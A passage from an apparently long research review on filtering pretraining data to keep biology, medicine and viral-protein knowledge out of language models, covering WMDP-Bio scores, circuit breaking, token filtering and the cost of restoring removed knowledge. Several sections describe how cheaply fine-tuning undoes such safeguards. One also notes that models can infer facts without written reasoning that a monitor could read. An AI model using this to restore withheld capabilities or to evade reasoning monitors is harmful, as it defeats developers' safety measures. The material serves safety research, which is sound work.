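In the second stage, ModernBERT-Large, a small neural network that the researchers had trained to classify documents, reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains proxy knowledge. In the paper's illustration, a sentence about Albert Camus passes the blocklist. The blocklist flags advice to cover your cough to prevent spreading pathogens, but the classifier clears it. The researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little, so they set the classifier to reject a document if any part of it scored above roughly 1%. Even with both stages running throughout,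 the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of scientific papers and of questions with answers. One model trained on everything, and the two main filtered models differed in how the researchers treated the last phase:

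| Model | Filter in the first phase | Documents removed | Filter in the last phase | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Weak filter | blocklist only | 8.42% | blocklist, then classifier | 4.96% |
| Strong filter | blocklist only | 8.42% | blocklist only | 9.36% |

The "weak" filter is weaker only in the last phase. In the first phase, both filters deleted every document that the blocklist flagged, about 35 million in all. To keep the amount of training equal, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice. For the weak filter's last phase, they also replaced the deleted documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still trained on plenty of science.

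Everything else about the models was the same, so any large difference in their scores should come from the change in training text. A small difference could also come from chance, since the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

The researchers measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions cover biological processes and laboratory techniques that are related to biological threats but harmless to discuss. A high score shows that a model knows these facts, but it is weak evidence that the model could help anyone carry out a dangerous project.

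Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, presumably because the experts wrote the correct answers more carefully and with more qualifications than the wrong ones. When the team gave three larger models the options without the question, the models chose the right answer 50–55% of the time, and all three were right on the same 405 questions. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

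A model that has learned no dual-use biology could therefore score well above 25%, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. For one, the robust version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868.

For the cloze version, the model never sees the options side by side. A program puts each of the four answers after the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it:

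$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}; \theta)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is one of the answers, $a_i$ is its $i$-th token and $|a|$ is its length. Dividing by the length stops a long answer from losing merely because it contains more tokens. The answer with the highest $s$ counts as the model's choice. This method doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the researchers removed 197 such questions, leaving 1,076.

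The 405 discarded questions seem to require some biology. The unfiltered model answered 73.3% of them correctly, compared with 56.8% for the weakly filtered model and 49.1% for the strongly filtered one. If the right option had stood out only by its length or style, filtering biology from the training data should have made no difference. A reader who knows the field can probably often tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question, so the robust version leaves out some questions that test real knowledge along with those that can be guessed.

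The filter was also aimed directly at the material on the test, because the 24,453 labelled papers include the ones the experts used to write the questions. A developer with only a general description of what a model shouldn't know will probably build a less accurate filter, and will find it harder to tell what the filter missed.

### Scores on biology and on everything else

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last four rows show results on standard tests of general ability. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible continuation of a situation.

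| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, robust version | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

On the cloze version, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. With 1,076 questions, luck alone would move a guesser's score by a point or two. On the robust version they scored 34–35%, too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same experiment, says the best filters brought WMDP-Bio down to near chance. This fits the cloze scores but overstates the drop in the multiple-choice scores, where the filters removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

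The remaining nine or ten points may come from shortcuts, since a question stayed in the robust version if even one of the three larger models failed to guess it. A model that knows school biology can also rule out some options. Either explanation would fit the lower cloze scores, because both rely on comparing the options. But the filter may also have missed some documents, and the cloze version could easily fail to detect a little remaining knowledge, since even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on it.

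The filtered models could have scored lower only because filtering had removed examples of multiple-choice biology questions, which teach the test format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after running the blocklist over them. Both models' scores on the robust version rose by about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

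The general scores hardly changed. The strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU could be a side effect of deleting so much text, but it could also reflect the intended loss of biology knowledge, since four of MMLU's 57 subjects overlap with biology. The weak-filter model gained seven points on LAMBADA, though deleting virology papers has no obvious connection to finishing passages. The replacement documents may have helped, or scores on this test may vary a lot between training runs. I would not read much into a difference of one or two points, and any general damage was probably small.

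The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with slightly more parameters and far more training, scores 72.4%. The experiment shows that a filter can keep out most of what a modest model would have learned. A stronger model might infer more of the missing material from the biology left in the training data.

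### The same questions with a passage

To test what the filtered models could do with documents, the researchers needed questions they could ask both closed-book and open-book. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about the abstract of each of 1,000 labelled papers. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

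The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. They had learned English and general science from the other 90% or so of the training text, which was enough to find an answer in a paragraph about an unfamiliar subject. EleutherAI suggests that the small gap arose because a model does best when it can combine the passage with what it learned in training.

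The open-book test was easy in two respects. Every model received exactly the right abstract, with no outdated or misleading pages, whereas search agents often do badly because they find the wrong documents or ignore the right ones. Each answer was also contained in a single paragraph. A filtered model might fall well behind an unfiltered one on tasks that take more background knowledge, such as comparing twenty papers or judging which of two conflicting results to believe, but this test can't show whether it would.

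O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can connect a model to a search tool could also use the search tool directly, so the model may add little. This is convincing when someone only needs to look up a single fact, but less so when they can find a paper and can't follow it, because the model can also explain the paper.

The same result can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and give only vetted biologists access to a database of the missing papers.

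### Circuit breaking

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after training. The model learns the subject as usual, and the developer then trains it to scramble its own processing whenever the subject comes up. The scrambling acts on the model's hidden states. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers in the original model's hidden state for a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ is the modified model's, circuit breaking aims for

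$$h'(x) \cdot h(x) \approx 0 \quad \text{for text in the forget domain}$$

$$h'(x) \approx h(x) \quad \text{for text in the retain domain}$$

The forget domain is the subject the model is meant not to know, and the retain domain is everything it is meant to keep. A product of zero means the two lists point in unrelated directions, so the later parts of the network can't use the new list as they used the old one.

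The two methods worked about equally well on closed-book questions. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the robust version of WMDP-Bio, and filtering gave lower scores on the cloze version. But on the open-book test, a model with circuit breaking often failed even when the abstract it was given contained the answer, because the abstract itself triggered the scrambling. Filtering can't do this because it only affects what the model learns, not how it handles a document later.

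Circuit breaking held up much less well under further training. A small amount of training on the withheld subject returned scores to the unfiltered model's level. Training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats also made circuit breaking ineffective, so a user who adapts the model for a harmless purpose could remove the safeguard by accident. The same Wikipedia training did not change the filtered models' scores.

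This is likely because a model with circuit breaking still has the facts in its weights. Its failure resembles the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found, except that a developer caused it on purpose. The filtered model would have to learn the facts from scratch, which takes longer and requires text that contains them.

Combining the two methods worked best overall. The combined models lacked the knowledge and had trouble using a passage that supplied it. But none of the models remained resistant when the researchers both trained them further on the subject and gave them the abstract.

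O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the labelled papers with wrong information and added the results to the last phase of a filtered model's training. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and on most tests it tended to raise the model's scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the model how biology papers sound, which helped it guess. (They also think that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the model never acquired a coherent false belief.)

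### Facts and manners

Filtering seems less effective at preventing unwanted behaviour than at keeping out unwanted facts. Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from that work and found that the filtered one was only slightly harder to change through further training.

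One possible explanation is that a model needs precise information from a small number of documents to state a scientific fact, but needs no particular document to be rude or to comply with a bad request. This is still a hypothesis, and the models in the toxicity experiments were much smaller, but it agrees with the evidence on how often a model must see a fact to learn it. If a model learns an obscure fact only after seeing it several times, deleting most of the documents that state the fact should be enough to prevent the model from learning it.

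### Anthropic's filtering experiment

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment with a less dramatic result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every training document with a classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on both the filtered and unfiltered data.

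Chen and colleagues put much of their work into choosing the classifier. They tested six kinds on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best, but running it over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that did almost as well. When they added Claude as a second check on what the small model had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents used in the comparison.

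With the small classifier alone, accuracy on questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model thus kept about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. Scores for code, prose and MMLU did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy.

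By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% and 46% of the advantage over chance on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions. The two experiments' results are therefore closer than "33%" and "near chance" make them look. Most of the apparent difference comes from stricter tests that O'Brien and colleagues used and Anthropic's post doesn't include. Anthropic's unfiltered model was also only 8.7 points above chance, which leaves little room to measure a filter's effect, and the 33% comes from one threshold selected from several.

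Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training or a document in the context would restore the missing knowledge, and leave both questions for later work. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which reports an experiment with medical text, cites the two studies together as encouraging evidence for filtering.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore knowledge that a developer withheld or removed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards for open-weight models consistently failed within several hundred training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.

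They trained the filtered models on the labelled biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models' scores rose but, according to EleutherAI, stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. EleutherAI calls this "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it expects that enough good data would overcome any filter.

The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100 of computing, and they found a similar cost for the largest protein model in their own experiment. They treat the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas EleutherAI reports a remaining gap. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a run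 several times as long would still cost only a few hundred dollars.

The price is for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to train a language model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, including writing the exam questions. They suggest that a good training collection alone could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. They also expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. Nobody has measured how much worse the training works with poorer data, so the cost to someone without the labelled papers is unknown.

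In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the measured resistance comes from the missing information, but they limit this conclusion to their own runs and training budget.

Their criticism doesn't affect the closed-book results, which O'Brien and colleagues measured before any further training. Those results remain good evidence that filtering kept most of the proxy knowledge out of the weights. It also remains true that, under the training methods in the study, the filtered models took far longer to reach a given score than the models with circuit breaking. The criticism does cast doubt on the explanation for that difference. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works for the claim that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it lacks the underlying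 capability. Developers could use such evidence to help show that a model is safe. If other properties of a model can make it learn faster or slower, resistance is a much weaker sign that the capability is missing. But the runs by Rosati and colleagues lasted only a few hundred steps, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000.

A more direct check would be to look for traces of the missing facts in the models' hidden states, as Gekhman and colleagues did for facts that models never stated. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that others could do this kind of research.

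O'Brien, the lead researcher, has since argued in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because people can restore the knowledge through further training or supply it in the context. He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and he expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. The *Deep Ignorance* models were all the same size, so they provide no test of that prediction.

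## Whether withholding training data works better in larger models

Filtering may work less well as models grow, as O'Brien predicts, because large models tend to learn rare facts better than small ones and so might learn more from the text that a filter misses. But an unfiltered model also learns more about a subject as it grows, so the filter has more learning to prevent. In two experiments from 2026, one using medical text and the other using proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, though, and a little further training closed the gap.

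### Filtering by document and by token

Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They wanted to keep the models from learning medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. Among the subjects they wanted the models to retain, they watched biology most closely. They counted symptoms, treatments and diseases as medicine, but not psychology, public health or childcare.

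A document filter deletes a whole page if a classifier judges it to be medical. About half of the tokens on the pages it flagged weren't medical, so it also deletes a lot of other text. It misses medical text too, since about 77% of all pages contained at least some medical tokens. For example, it might keep a news story about a hospital strike that includes one sentence about a disease.

A token filter keeps the page and acts only on the medical words. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In the first, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. The training loss becomes

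$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta)$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the second version, removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the word. Removal leaves holes in the sentences, but masking might let the model learn something about medical words from seeing them next to others.

The researchers labelled tokens with the help of a sparse autoencoder, because labelling every token by hand would have been impractical. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's hidden states into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. The researchers found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter"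 rather than just "catheter". Running Gemma over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. The classifier uses the text before and after each token, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

In tests on models with 521 million parameters, each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all training tokens, depending on its setting. When the filters reduced performance on medicine equally, the token filter consistently reduced performance on biology less.

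### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford calculate a compute slowdown. They take a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If $C_f$ is the computing used to train the filtered model and $C_b$ is the amount an unfiltered model would need, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

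At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. An unfiltered model could therefore have matched the token-filtered one on medical text with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. The filtered model would probably need even more than 7,000 times its computing to match the unfiltered one, because its loss falls more slowly as computing increases.

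These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its number of parameters, so the computing used in training grew roughly with the square of the model's size. A 30-fold slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in their main series had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to come from extending the unfiltered trend beyond that series and is less certain than the 30-fold one. Even so, token filtering worked much better than document filtering, and it was better at every size they tested.

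The slowdown grew with size for both kinds of filter. Suppose that the loss on medical text follows $aC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and $bC^{-\beta}$ with it, where $C$ is the computing used. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

The researchers found that $\beta$ was smaller than $\alpha$, so the exponent of $C$ is positive and the slowdown keeps growing for as long as both trends continue. But $\beta$ was still above zero, which means that larger filtered models were better at medical text than smaller ones, even though they were further behind unfiltered models of their own size. A developer worried about whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing should care about its absolute ability, which the slowdown doesn't measure.

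### Medical exams and health questions

Rathi and Radford also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice exams. Filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and made no difference in other subjects. The researchers didn't give these exams to smaller models because even the unfiltered ones were too weak for a filter to have a measurable effect. The exams confirm that filtering removed medical knowledge at one model size. The evidence that filtering works better in larger models comes from the loss on text.

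The difference is clearer in the models' answers to ordinary health questions. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria. A model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Token filtering reduced the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4 graded as correct tenfold according to the paper's text, or up to twentyfold according to a figure caption.

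To test whether removing medical training data makes a model harder to control, Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that token-filtered models learn to tell familiar text from unfamiliar, and that this is enough for them to learn to refuse. The smallest token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered models at telling medical tokens from others, but the difference shrank as model size increased.

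### Mislabelled tokens

The classifier disagreed with the sparse-autoencoder labels on about 11% of tokens, and those labels also contained mistakes. To measure how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. The first few added errors sharply reduced the slowdown, but once there were many, adding more made little difference.

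A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. This removes more useful text, but it removes a larger share of the text on the subject being withheld, and a big enough model can still learn most other subjects from what remains. In the experiment, aggressive filtering gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge as the models grew, though it lowered performance on all subjects.

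Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as a token filter trained on labels for single tokens. A strong token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels did better than the weaker one, but a strong document classifier trained the same way did worse. Rough labels could therefore be useful for subjects that have no reliable ones.

Filtering was much less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. The slowdown was roughly ten times smaller, evidently because the model kept much of what it had already learned about the subject.

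### Protein models trained without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to fill in missing letters in these strings, and in doing so learn which sequences are likely to work. Researchers use them to study and design proteins, and developers usually release the weights.

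The team trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the sequences. Protein databases record which organism a sequence comes from, so this filter didn't depend on a text classifier.

Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins, and the increase grew with model size. The loss on other proteins hardly changed at any size. The table shows results from two further tests on viral proteins and the cost of restoring the original loss through further training. The mutation test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The contact test measures how well a model predicts which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds.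 The dollar figures for the smaller models are converted from the paper's computing estimates at the rate it uses for the largest model.

| Parameters | Mutation test, change in correlation | Contact test, change in precision | Computing cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | not significant | – | under $1 |
| 35 million | not significant | – | under $1 |
| 150 million | not significant | −1.6 points | about $1 |
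| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 points | about $14–15 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 points | $47–79 |

The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one. As with medicine, a larger filtered model was better at the withheld subject than a smaller one.

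The averages also hide large differences between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the added loss in the 3-billion-parameter model, probably because the unfiltered models had learned that family best. Scores for some other families barely changed on the mutation test. These tests measure prediction, and Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to estimate biological risk from such scores.

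The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. They trained each model for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2 models. The effect of filtering on the larger models was still growing when training stopped, which suggests that a full run would have produced a bigger gap.

Developers have already released biological models with similar exclusions. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins, and its developers reported much worse predictions for viral mutations but little change elsewhere. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody knows how much capability this filter removed, because there is no unfiltered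 version of Evo 2 to compare with.

### Whether recovery gets cheaper with size

The two papers seem to disagree about tamper resistance. Rathi and Radford found that the further training models needed to recover, as a share of their original training, fell as models got larger. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose, and they describe their result as contrary to the earlier one.

The most obvious reason is that the two teams divided by different things. The share is

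$$\frac{\text{tokens needed for recovery}}{\text{tokens used in the original training}}$$

Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. Both teams could therefore observe the same rise in recovery tokens and report opposite trends when they express those tokens as a share of original training. For example, suppose that a model ten times larger needs three times as many tokens to recover. Its share would be three-tenths of the smaller model's if it had ten times as much original training, but three times the smaller model's if both had the same amount.

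This probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the number of tokens needed to recover also seems to change differently with model size in the two settings. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a similar medical experiment with language models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. After document filtering, the smallest model needed 130,000 tokens of medical text to match its unfiltered counterpart, and the largest needed 100,000. Among the protein models, larger models needed more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer, since larger models improve faster with each step of training, but filtering had also left them with a wider gap to close. Protein sequences may be harder to catch up on than medical prose, or the different training schedules may have changed how far behind the filtered models started. The experiments can't separate these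 explanations.

Someone trying to restore the withheld knowledge has to pay for the computing, so the total amount matters more than the percentage. Larger models need more computing per token, and in the protein experiment the total rose steeply with model size. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, recovery would cost less than $10,000 for a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one tested. Nobody has tested a model close to that size, and the estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the withheld data, though most protein sequences are public. Recovery also slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved those for viral ones.

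Filtering was still harder to undo than unlearning. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's hidden states much as circuit breaking does. To recover, the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, so most of the extra resistance came from filtering individual tokens.

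### Training against a subject

A filter prevents training on a subject, but it doesn't train the model to be bad at that subject. Glarou and Jaggi added a step that does. They first removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, and then used the most medical quarter of that removed text as negative examples. In its simplest form, an ordinary training step changes the weights by

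$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta;\ \text{kept text})$$

where $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The model moves against that direction, so its predictions improve. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step in the opposite direction on medical text:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta \nabla L(\theta;\ \text{medical text})$$

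This makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and $c$ controls how much worse. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the accidental damage to other subjects.

The next table shows how many million tokens of medical research text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Glarou and Jaggi applied both RMU and suppression to models trained with document filtering.

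| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression required about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone at the largest size, up from three times at the smallest. Glarou and Jaggi used a smaller $c$ for the largest model, so stronger suppression can't explain the final increase. The side effects were moderate. Loss on general text was only slightly higher than the unfiltered model's, but performance on biology questions fell more than it did under document filtering alone.

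But the 2.09 million tokens, though 20 times as many, are still only 0.010% of what the largest model saw in its original training, and O'Brien and colleagues had used up to 305 million tokens on their filtered models. The measure may also make recovery look easier than it is, because a model can get better at predicting research articles by learning how researchers write, without learning much medicine. On medical questions, the suppressed models stayed behind the document-filtered models throughout the tests but ended up level with the token-filtered ones. The 20-fold figure therefore doesn't show that usable medical knowledge is 20 times harder to restore.

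Glarou and Jaggi also found that knowledge can seem thoroughly suppressed but return almost immediately with further training. The software that adjusts a model's weights keeps a running record of earlier steps. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the loss on medical text was far higher at the end of training, but nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of further training. Keeping separate records raised the loss less, but it did much less harm to performance on biology and resisted recovery as well or better, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have chosen the worse method.

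### Fragments in unrelated documents

Filters can also fail because useful text appears in places where nobody would look for it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on English web pages. Some of those pages contained a little French, such as an English speaker's remark ending in "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". According to Rathi and Radford, GPT-2 learned basic French from such fragments and could use it when given a suitable prompt.

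A document filter aimed at French would have had to either delete every English page containing a French phrase or leave those phrases in. A token filter can remove the phrase and keep the rest of the page, which is one reason it works better on medicine.

A language may be unusually easy to learn from stray fragments, though. Almost every French sentence contains common words and shows how the grammar works, so a model can learn the same basics from a thousand unrelated fragments. Fragments help it learn a specialist fact only if they happen to concern that fact. Stray phrases are therefore more likely to teach a model the vocabulary and general outline of a subject than its obscure details.

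Rathi and Radford trained their token classifier to find text about medicine. Some text may make a model better at medicine without mentioning it, and even a perfect classifier of this kind would miss that text. They suggest that future filters could estimate how much each piece of text contributes to an ability and remove the pieces that contribute most.

### Facts that a model can infer

A model may also work out a missing fact from others still in its training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by hiding the identities of five cities. They called Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities, including its distance of 16,900 km from Sydney. None of the statements identified the city, and the other cities were all at least 2,000 km away.

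Someone with a map could usually find Paris from its distances to three known cities. The model had no map and saw each distance separately during training, with Paris labelled "City 50337". It could still answer that City 50337 is in France, and it could answer questions about the local food, which had never come up in fine-tuning. Across ten fine-tuned models and all five cities, the answers were consistently better than a baseline designed to account for lucky guesses.

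The models did this without writing out any reasoning, and they seem to have made the inference during fine-tuning rather than when questioned. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when it was given up to 200 of the statements in its context and not allowed to reason in writing.

A filter that searches for a dangerous fact would not flag any of these statements. But the experiment made the inference much easier than it would normally be in pre-training. Each city had about 5,000 statements, all using the same name for it and all in one small dataset. The model had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, whereas a filtered model might have no existing concept of the withheld fact to connect anything to. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, since the models failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another task, and leave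 open whether it matters in practice.

Later work suggests that the ability isn't limited to recognising famous cities. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* trained models on scattered descriptions of where places in a simulated city lie relative to one another. The models could then state the relative positions of places that the training text had never compared, and they learned how roads connected from descriptions of individual routes. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines inferences that combine examples of behaviour with facts stated earlier in training. It also cites evidence that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour without being told what it is.

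The protein experiment suggests the opposite. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families. They conclude that their models depended on data from each family and didn't readily make up for its absence with data from related families. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a narrow set of data, but a protein model with 650 million parameters may be a poor guide to what a large language model can infer.

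The trend that both filtering experiments found could eventually reverse in larger models. GPT-4 made better inferences than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, and both are now old models. Rathi and Radford accept that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few documents found through search. The benefit of filtering would then rise with model size before falling. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters to test this.

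They expect filtering to remain useful even then. A model that lacks the background would have to reason at length about a dangerous question, and a separate program could read that reasoning and intervene. This depends on the model reasoning in writing. The models that identified City 50337 had made the inference before anyone asked, and left no written reasoning for a program to read.

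## Models built so that knowledge can be taken out

A developer who relies on data filtering has to train a new model each time they want to withhold another subject. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by changing how a model learns, so that facts either never reach its weights or end up where a developer can delete them. The designs work in small models, though some of the removals are less complete than they appear from the headline numbers. The best-tested design confines a subject to its own set of weights, and researchers have tried it in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

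### Training text without names

Most facts are about something with a name. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a name-recognition program to replace names throughout the training text with placeholders. "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" becomes something like "PERSON74 was born in GPE12", where GPE covers countries, cities and states. A name keeps the same placeholder within a document, so the model can still learn to follow who did what. But placeholders aren't consistent across documents, so the model can't connect facts about Obama from different documents.

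The program also replaces the names in each question and any accompanying passage with placeholders. The model answers with a placeholder, and the program puts the real name back.

The researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on ordinary text and the other on the anonymised version. They then fine-tuned both on each test's training questions. The table gives results for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens. In LAMA, the model fills in a word missing from a short factual statement. In FEVER, it judges whether evidence supports a claim, and in HaluBench, whether an answer is faithful to its source.

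| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA, with evidence | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| SQuAD, with evidence | 55.9 | 59.8 |
| Natural Questions, with evidence | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| FEVER, with evidence | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| HaluBench, with evidence | 64.3 | 74.7 |

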